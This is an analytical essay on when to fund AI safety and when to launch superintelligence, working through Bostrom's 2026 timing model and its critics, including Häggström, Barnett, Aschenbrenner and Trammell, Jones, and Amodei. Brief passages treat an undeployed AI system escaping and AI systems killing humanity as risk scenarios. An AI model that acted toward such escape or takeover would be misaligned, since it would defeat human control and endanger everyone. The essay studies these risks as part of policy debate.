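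They think the model's biggest weakness is how it treats other people's research. If governments and companies will do most of the safety work anyway, the timing of the funder's spending hardly matters. The model also has AGI arriving on the same date whatever the funder does, so it leaves out policies that might slow AI down and safety research, such as RLHF, that might speed it up.

### What money can buy in each year

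These models assume that a dollar buys much the same research in any year, apart from gradual changes in price. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, argues that short timelines may be a weaker reason to spend quickly than they seem. If AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, there is too little time to train people and start organisations, so talent limits progress more than money does. Experienced researchers should therefore concentrate on the near term, but funders may do more good in scenarios where AI reaches that point around 2035. By then, they might also be able to hire huge numbers of trustworthy AIs as researchers. Anthropic's $4-an-hour agents are an early sign of how cheap that labour could be.

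Some opportunities expire, though. *we need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that money can buy things in 2026 that it won't be able to buy in 2028, such as influence over politicians who are still forming their views on AI. A funder who expects to need a large field of researchers in 2030 also has to pay for their training before then.

Companies face a different version of the choice because they can't save this month's compute for next year. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company during 18 months of rapid progress. The company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Moving some of the customers' compute to safety, with relatively more at the beginning, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. These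 figures follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts. In the model, it is better to move compute early because early safety work protects against all the danger that follows, and because customers get less value from the compute at the start, when the AI is weaker. If OpenAI left most of its pledged compute to the final year, it would get this order backwards.

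## Bostrom's calculation of when to launch superintelligence

The calculations of how much to spend on safety mostly treat the date of advanced AI as fixed. But if funding can bring that date forward and a pause can push it back, we also need to know which date would be best. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to work this out for people alive now. He takes a person-affecting view, which leaves out everyone who might be born later.

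Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation may kill the patient, but without it the disease will. Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette instead, which suggests that people would be safe if they didn't play. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing for those who are still alive when it arrives.

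### The 97% threshold

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has about 40 years left to live. With it, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

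(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so x has to be below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or 97%.

This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

The calculation also assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. If people have a constant yearly chance m of dying, and each year is worth a fraction ρ less than the one before, their remaining life is worth 1 ÷ (m + ρ) years. With a discount rate ρ of 3%, the 40 years are worth about 18 and the 1,400 are worth about 33. This lowers the threshold from 97% to 44%.

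The 97% is the point at which launching stops raising life expectancy, not a recommendation. A choice between launching now and never launching also leaves out the option of waiting until a launch is safer.

### What a year of waiting has to achieve

Suppose that 2.5% of people die each year (one in 40) and that launching today would kill everyone with a probability of 20%. If the launch goes ahead now, each person has an 80% chance of surviving it and getting the longer life. If it happens in a year, they have to survive the year as well. Writing p for the risk after the wait, waiting is better when

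0.975 × (1 − p) > 0.80.

This requires p to be below 17.9%, so the year has to cut the risk by about two percentage points, or a tenth of what it was. More generally, the necessary cut is

d × (1 − p₀) ÷ (1 − d),

where d is the yearly death rate and p₀ is the risk of launching now. If p₀ is 50%, the year has to cut it by only 1.3 points. If p₀ is 1%, waiting can't pay, because even removing the risk completely would save fewer people than die during the year.

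The example leaves out the value of the year people live while they wait. That hardly matters if success brings 1,400 years of life, but if it brought only 60, cutting the risk by about a third of a percentage point would be enough to justify the wait. The example also leaves out other disasters that might happen during the year, improvements in the quality of life, and everyone not yet born.

The death rate makes a bigger difference. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day add up to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's eight billion people. He gets 2.5% by assuming that people have 40 years left on average and die at a constant rate. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so about a third as many would die during a short delay as in his model. At 0.8%, delaying another year is worthwhile if it cuts a 20% risk by about 0.6 percentage points.

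### The best delay

To find the best launch date, Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the risk by the same percentage every year. The expected number of years a person has left, if the launch happens after t years, is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁

where m₀ is the death rate before launch, m₁ is the death rate afterwards and r is the rate at which the risk falls. The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive by the chance that the launch goes well and by the life expectancy that follows. E(t) is highest at

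t = (1 ÷ r) × ln(p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)),

and if this is negative, it is best to launch immediately. Some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk of 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | now | now | now | now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | now | now | now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
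| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The 31.4 years is what the formula gives. The paper's own table repeats the 14.3 from the neighbouring column, apparently by mistake.

Long delays are best only when the risk is high and falls slowly. If the risk falls quickly, the launch is soon safe enough. If it hardly falls at all, people die during the delay while the launch becomes little safer. Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually modest.

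That conclusion is much weaker at the actual death rate. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, using the actual death rate of 0.8% instead of 2.5% lengthens the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years. The risk at launch is then about 6% instead of 19%. Allowing for the aging of today's population would shorten the delay slightly, but it would still be many years.

Discounting usually lengthens the delay too, because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries much more than the harm of dying soon. With a 3% discount rate and Bostrom's death rate, the best delay in the same example rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. Discounting can shorten the delay if life after the launch is much better than life now, since impatient people want the better life sooner. But even if life afterwards would be infinitely good, at the same discount rate and with risk falling by 10% a year, it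 is best to wait whenever the risk is above 34%.

Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. He allows for this by valuing a life in proportion to its length raised to the power 0.74, a figure based on research in health economics. This makes the best delays somewhat longer. But leaving discounting aside, someone with these preferences and 40 years left would still accept a coin toss between immediate death and 103 more years, which many people would surely refuse.

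### Developing quickly and pausing late

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly, then be prepared to pause briefly before deploying it fully. He expects safety researchers to learn much more from the finished system than from its predecessors, so a month of work at that stage should reduce the risk more than a month now.

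In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. If the risk is 20% when the pause starts, pausing for 16 months would reduce it to 10.5% and pausing for another five years would only reduce it to 8.1%, so a short pause achieves most of the reduction that a long one could.

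Bostrom also lets the decision-maker in this scenario speed up the development of AGI. If the initial risk is 20% or 50%, the best choice is then to build AGI immediately and launch it 16 months later. If the initial risk is 80% or more, the best choice is not to speed up development at all.

The effects of the speed and the pause are easier to see separately. The following table uses his rates of safety progress and an initial risk of 20%, and gives the share of people now alive who could expect to survive until the launch and through it:

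| Plan | Risk at launch | Survivors, 2.5% death rate | Survivors, 0.8% death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI now, no pause | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| AGI now, 16-month pause | 10.5% | 87% | 89% |
| AGI in five years, no pause | 15.5% | 75% | 81% |
| AGI in five years, 16-month pause | 8.1% | 79% | 88% |

At Bostrom's death rate, getting AGI five years sooner saves many lives with or without a pause. At the actual rate, it changes the result by about one percentage point, and for the worse if there is no pause. Pausing adds 7 to 9 points. Funding that only brings AGI forward therefore has little value in the last column, and most of the benefit depends on whether anyone would pause.

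When Bostrom assumed that almost nobody would die during the pause, the best pause in this scenario lengthened from 9 months to 16 months for an initial risk of 20%, and from 16 months to more than six years for a risk of 50%. He also considered that systems close to AGI might make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons. Doubling the death rate during the pause shortened the best pause to about four months at a risk of 20%.

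The rapid safety progress at the start of the pause is an assumption, and nobody has evidence of how large it would be. The model also allows catastrophe only at launch. If a finished but undeployed system could escape or be stolen, the pause would carry its own risk, and reaching that stage quickly would be more dangerous.

Developers can learn from tests during a pause, so fixing its length in advance may not be the best plan. In another version of Bostrom's calculation, they test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, and the chance that it fails equals its current risk. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Testing lengthened the average pause from 3.9 to 5 years in one scenario and shortened it from 6.3 to 4.2 years in another. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

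### Whose risk and whose decision

The best launch date varies widely between people. For someone with a 10% chance of dying this year, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it cuts a 20% risk of AI catastrophe by about 9 percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to give everyone, so she loses almost nothing by waiting a year. People who are poor or unhappy also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Bostrom argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should therefore favour an earlier date.

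In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that most people don't think about their lives this way. He expects that most would find it absurd to be asked what chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for living to 1,000, and that few would say even 1%. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom never mentions consent.

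Bostrom thinks people's concern for one another roughly cancels out, because a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers. This argument doesn't answer the objection about consent. A patient can refuse an operation even if the surgeon has correctly calculated that it would lengthen her life, but nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone.

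Haggstrom also suspects that the narrow focus on living people lets Bostrom recommend haste and then deny having done so. Bostrom does say that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. But politicians are more likely to remember the slogan than the qualifications.

### Counting people not yet born

In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. In the model, a 20% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of a fifth of humanity. For someone who cares about future generations, the 20% chance of extinction is far worse, because if a fifth of humanity died, the survivors could rebuild and have descendants.

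Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical waste*, had based the argument on future people. Very advanced technology could support an enormous population across the reachable universe, so each year of delay prevents a huge number of worthwhile lives. He still concluded that utilitarians (who want to maximise total well-being) should concentrate on safety rather than speed. If the universe's resources will last a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of them, while extinction loses them all. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of ten million years.

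The abstract of the 2003 paper adds that utilitarians with a person-affecting view should accept a modified version of this conclusion. The 2026 paper works out such a view in detail and finds much less reason to wait. Bostrom has not withdrawn the earlier argument, and he leaves it to later work to include future generations in the analysis.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a 2021 essay by Binder, connects the two approaches. It weighs the risk of launching AGI against the other dangers that threaten humanity in the meantime. If only humanity's survival matters, the best moment to launch is when

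r × p ÷ (1 − p) = h,

where h is the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity. To use an invented figure, if h is 0.1% and the AI risk falls from 20% by 10% a year, the best delay is 29 years, and the risk at launch is just under 1%. If h is 1%, the delay is only eight years. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The essay also warns that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger risks, so giving them better safety methods might not always make humanity safer.

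### Ord's graph

Ord also counts future people when he calculates the value of an advancement. That value depends on whether the advancement brings humanity's end sooner. In his essay for Forethought, he graphs quality of life against time. The curve rises until humanity ends, when it drops to zero. Advancing all progress by a year shifts the curve one year to the left, but the end may or may not move with it.

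Suppose that humanity has five years left and that the quality of life starts at 1 and rises by 1 each year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary progress | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| A year ahead, same end date | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| A year ahead, end comes a year sooner | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 14 |

Ord compares the last case to skipping an early song on an album that keeps getting better. You hear the best songs sooner but hear less music in total.

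Someone who discounts the future might still prefer the third row, because its good years come sooner. Ord finds this defence of progress troubling, because it works only by giving less weight to the people who live at the end.

If all AI research sped up by a year, safety research and capability would both arrive a year early, so the launch would come a year sooner with the same risk. Funding that speeds up capability alone is worse, because it leaves a year less for safety research before the launch.

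### Replies from supporters of speed

In an Effective Altruism Forum essay, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) argues that nobody can predict the effects of AI policy over billions of years when experts can't agree about the effects of housing policy over 20 years. He therefore gives most weight to the medicines and prosperity that AI could bring to people alive today.

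Barnett's main objection to Bostrom's 2003 argument is that an AI catastrophe would differ from an asteroid impact. An asteroid could leave the Earth without intelligent life, but AI systems that killed humanity might go on to build a civilisation and settle the universe. The loss would then be eight billion lives, which Barnett considers terrible but much smaller than the loss of every future life. His objection assumes the AI civilisation would be worth having, and he thinks computers could be conscious and have moral value. If they can't, or if their lives are miserable, the loss is as large as Bostrom thought.

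A commenter on the essay also questioned whether the far future is so unpredictable. Someone looking at chimpanzees five million years ago could not have foreseen history in any detail, but might have guessed that a much more intelligent species would become dominant and that there would be fewer chimpanzees.

Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. His examples agree with the earlier calculation, in which a one-year delay had to cut a 20% risk by 0.6 to 2 points to be worthwhile. He says that nearly a billion people would die during a ten-year delay, but at 170,000 deaths a day the total would be about 620 million.

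He favours acceleration because he thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. Aeroplanes, cars and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, noticed what went wrong and fixed it. This is a good argument about failures that people survive and can then fix. It may also apply to a catastrophe preceded by many smaller warnings, but not to one without them. Another commenter pointed out that if society learns by adapting to technology, very fast progress leaves less time to learn.

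Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for faster growth in a 2020 paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, and again with Philip Trammell in a 2024 paper of the same title. They accept that extinction matters enormously. As Bostrom summarises the 2020 version, humanity may be in a "time of perils", when it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten this period and make long-term survival more likely, even if it raised the risk in the near term.

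Suppose the dangerous period lasts 100 years with a 1% risk of extinction each year. Humanity then has a 37% chance of surviving it. If faster growth halves the period but raises the yearly risk to 1.5%, the chance rises to 47%. But if each new technology carries a fixed risk when people first use it, developing the same technologies twice as fast doubles the yearly risk, and the chance of survival stays at about 37%.

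Much of the risk from superintelligence seems fixed in this way, because it comes from the launch itself. Growth helps only if richer societies spend more on making the launch safe, or if superintelligence arrives soon enough to protect people from other dangers.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones asks a similar question about wealth. In the model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which he published in a journal the following year, society chooses how many years to use an AI that makes consumption grow at rate g but has a chance δ of causing extinction in each year. It should continue as long as

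v(c) < g ÷ δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an average American, v is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption was about $40,000.

If the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year at a yearly risk of 1%, then g ÷ δ is 10, and society should use the AI until v rises from 6 to 10. If the yearly risk is 2%, then g ÷ δ is 5, and society should stop using it immediately.

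How long it takes v to reach 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Jones measures this with γ, which has the same role as η in GATE. At a yearly risk of 1%, his results are:

| γ | Years of using the AI | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

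When γ is above 1, wealth can improve a person's life only up to a limit. At γ = 2, the value of a year at consumption c is 7 − 1 ÷ c, where c is 1 today. That value is now 6 and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would justify at most a 14% chance of extinction (1 − 6 ÷ 7). With GATE's γ of 1.45, the limit would be about 27%, so even the enormous growth in GATE couldn't justify a higher risk.

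Jones finds that large risks can be acceptable if AI also reduces deaths from other causes, because people are then trading one risk of death for another, and the gain doesn't shrink as they get richer. This is why Bostrom accepts much larger risks than most of Jones's results allow. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would greatly extend life should be far more cautious, however rich it might make everyone.

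### An extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asks for "an extra year or two" before AI reaches the most dangerous levels of capability. Haggstrom had criticised one of Amodei's earlier essays for treating rapid progress as the only option. Amodei's request is close to the short pauses Bostrom often finds best, and much more modest than the global ban Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

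If superintelligence would have saved everyone who died during those two years, the delay would cause about 124 million deaths. A cut of 1.6 percentage points in the chance of killing eight billion people would save about as many in expectation. The break-even cut from a 20% risk is slightly smaller, about 1.3 points, because a failed launch would have saved nobody. With safety progress of 5% a year, two years would cut the risk by nearly 2 points, so the delay would be worthwhile. At Bostrom's death rate, the break-even cut is about 4 points, so the delay would not be worthwhile. If the initial risk is only 1%, a two-year delay can't be worthwhile at either death rate unless future generations also count.

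Supporters of a slower pace therefore have to show roughly how much the extra time would reduce the risk. Slower capability research doesn't automatically produce safety research, and the records of OpenAI and Anthropic leave it uncertain how much extra resources would help. Bostrom also warns that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so capability could jump when the pause ends. A credible proposal would specify what researchers would do with the time, which tests a system would have to pass, and what would happen if it still failed them after two years.

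They also have to show that the pause would hold. A leading company can delay on its own only until a rival catches up, probably within months. A two-year pause would therefore require an agreement between companies or governments. Governments could stop a rival from taking over, but Bostrom fears that they might exempt military projects, drive the work into secret programmes or never lift a ban. He thinks the United States and China might instead agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

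Supporters of an earlier launch have to show that it would save the people who would die during a delay. If new treatments always reached patients eight years after the launch, delaying the launch by a year would delay the treatments by a year. But if the number of clinical trials or hospitals determined when patients got the treatments, an earlier launch might save hardly anyone. Society could then use the extra years before launch to expand trials and hospitals, and lose much less by waiting.
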